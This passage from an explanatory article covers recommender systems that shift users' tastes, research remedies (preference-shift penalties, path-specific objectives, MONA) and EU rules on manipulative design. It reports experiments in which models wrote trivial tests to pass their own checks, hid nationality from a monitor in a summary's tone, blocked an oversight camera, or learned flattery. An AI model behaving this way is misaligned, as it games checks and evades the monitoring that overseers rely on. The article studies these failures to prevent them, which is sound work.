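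A gap in one limit can make another ineffective. For example, taking away an assistant's calendar tool achieves little if the assistant can still write, "Paste in your appointments for next week and I'll find a free evening."

### Myopic training

A ranker within all of these limits can still change people's tastes with videos from its catalogue, so researchers have also tried to remove its incentive to do so. The simplest method is myopic training, which rewards only the immediate result. OneRec's objective is already myopic across visits, because it doesn't reward the effects of one visit on later ones. The main weakness of myopic training is that a system can change people even without an incentive to, apart from the risk that an outer loop restores the long horizon.

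Carroll, Dragan and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's tastes as an angle, and all users started near 130°. Users with tastes near either of two other angles chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The recommender had only six actions, each a different mix of items.

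The simulated users learned what to expect from the service and gradually adopted tastes it seemed likely to satisfy. Similarly, Ines might find it convenient to like football if she expected to see mostly football. A recommender with a long horizon pushed users' tastes strongly towards one region. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly, just by showing them what brought immediate reward.

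### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such changes before a company releases a new recommender. A model learns from logs how people's tastes respond to what they see, and the company uses it to simulate the new recommender's effect on them. Training then rewards the recommender for choices that would also have suited users whose tastes had developed differently. For each item that a user picks, the objective adds up three values:

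xₜ · uₜ + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · ũₜ)

Here xₜ describes the item and uₜ describes the user's tastes at time t, so their product is the engagement that the item produces. The user's starting tastes are u₀, and ũₜ is what Carroll and colleagues call the user's "natural" tastes, the ones the user would have had at time t if the service had recommended items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two comparisons matter.

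Suppose both weights are 1. A video might be worth 0.9 to Ines by the tastes the service has given her, 0.1 by her starting tastes and 0.2 by her natural ones, for a total of 1.2. Another video with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would total 1.5, so training would favour it even though she would engage with it less.

In the simulation, recommenders with and without the penalty got these results:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by "natural" tastes | Total |
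|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but users chose things that had negative value by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this. The high totals in the last two rows are less impressive than they look, because those recommenders were rewarded for the total during training. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but it was about 30% for the long-horizon recommender, which most companies would consider enormous.

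Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would probably avoid training an untested recommender on its customers, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the learned model of users. When they tested these on the true simulated users, the penalised version scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimates, 15.15 and 7.17, ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised recommender at more than twice its actual score. A company that relied on such a model could badly underestimate the harm done by its worst recommender.

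The hardest assumption to justify is that we can know how a person's tastes would have changed naturally. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare Ines with a version of herself who could consider every video and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random recommendations instead. But random recommendations reflect whatever the catalogue contains. If 60% of the videos were about football, Ines's "natural" tastes might drift towards football, and the penalty would then encourage the service to push her that way. Comparing her with her starting tastes instead would penalise the service for helping her discover baking.

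The method also assumes that researchers know how tastes lead to choices. It has been tested only on simulated users, whose tastes researchers can look up to check whether the model was right, which they can't do for a person like Ines.

### Ignoring the path through the user

The penalty gives a recommender a reason to keep users close to particular tastes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to make the system indifferent to users' tastes. They call something "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be and an agent could do harm by deliberately influencing it. They give political beliefs as an example.

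Their method evaluates each action as though it had no effect on the delicate part of the world. It picks the action a that maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed if the system had taken some default action ā. The recommender still gets credit for a good recommendation, but not for clicks that it gains by changing the person.

For the simulated news reader with strong left-wing views, showing seven right-wing articles before 23 left-wing ones produced about 18 clicks, against 12 for left-wing articles alone. If the objective holds the reader's tastes at their starting values, the polarising plan produces 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks, fewer than left-wing articles alone.

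Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default recommender, using a rule for how tastes usually change, or freezing tastes at their current values. The frozen version still lets the system respond to changes it didn't plan. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long path, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one.

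They then tested the method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. An outer loop again copied the most accurate recommenders, but now scored them as though users' tastes had followed the default course. All three ways of estimating that course slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

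Tastes still drifted under the path-specific objective, and somewhat even under random recommendations. In this simulation, people grow more interested in whatever they see, so any service changes their tastes. This is also a problem for Carroll and colleagues' definition of natural tastes, since a random recommender changes tastes too.

The method therefore protects users only if the remaining influence is harmless, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They suggest that political preferences might be stable because these already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also warn that the content someone finds most interesting might radicalise them, in which case a recommender would radicalise them even with no incentive to do so.

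Z_ā is also hard to measure. An A/B test can compare people who saw different videos, but it can't show how Ines would respond to next month's videos if this month's hadn't changed her tastes. For more than one step, the method needs a simulation and assumptions that experiments can't fully check.

### Approval in place of outcomes

An agent that books a trip can't be purely myopic, since a search for flights earns nothing until a later step uses the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way to train such agents without rewarding them for later outcomes. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step i, training favours the action a that maximises

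r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action before seeing its results.

Suppose the Lisbon assistant asks Ines for standing permission to spend up to $100. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reward that request for every purchase it later made possible. MONA would reward it only according to the overseer's judgment at the time, and an overseer might reasonably decide that a weekend in Lisbon doesn't require standing permission.

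Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Google language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by tests it hadn't written.

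In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and MONA removed this behaviour. For example, the model with ordinary training described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and more doubtfully for an English one.

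The third experiment used a simple grid world where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second box, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA stops working if approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the score of the copy's decision, the model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the summary. So a video service that wanted MONA's protection would have to base approval on somebody's prediction of whether a recommendation would be good for users, not on whether they were still using the service a month later.

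This requires an overseer who can judge an action in advance, which is the hardest assumption for a recommender to meet. A reviewer can probably tell whether a request for Ines's calendar is reasonable, but not whether one video will start a hobby or deepen a grudge. A large service would also need a model to do most of the judging, and a recommender could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

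MONA doesn't prevent misbehaviour that pays off in a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, so a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could still learn to flatter its users. They also expect MONA to reduce performance in some cases. In January 2025, they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

None of the experiments in these three papers involved a language-model recommender. The two 2022 papers used simulated services with a handful of possible recommendations, and the language models in the MONA paper wrote code and reviewed loans. For a system that both talks and acts, MONA seems better suited to the recommender's requests for access than to its conversation, where templates or other limits on the text would reduce flattery more effectively.

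### Rules in the European Union

European law mostly regulates what companies' systems do to people, rather than how companies train them. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective, so a company couldn't defend itself just by pointing to its system's short horizon. But the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover an assistant that tricked Ines out of her savings, but probably not a feed that slowly narrowed her interests.

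The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the recommender's design. Without profiling, a ranker can't tailor a sequence of videos to Ines's weaknesses, but it can still show everyone the same angry videos.

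The Act also bans platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this ban excludes practices covered by older laws on unfair commerce and data protection, and doesn't apply to traders that aren't online platforms.

The Digital Fairness Act would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposal on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to agree on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. It isn't obvious whether a chatbot's persuasive reply would count as part of an "interface". The proposal concerns commercial practices, so it fits a misleading recommendation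 for a mixer better than a feed that makes Ines angrier about politics.

The European Commission's proposal would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want to go further by making non-personalised recommendations the default. The proposal would also ban advertising that targets minors or uses sensitive personal data. However, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission considered a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but left it out of the proposal. That ban would have come closer to addressing the problem in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where a chatbot learned to single out susceptible users.

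The proposal for shopping agents would both limit their actions and address incentives. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price), or none, and could change this setting at any time. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a purchase, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation whatever the setting. Before buying the mixer, Ines would then know that somebody had paid for the suggestion, though a warning and clear labels made only a modest difference in the e-book experiment.
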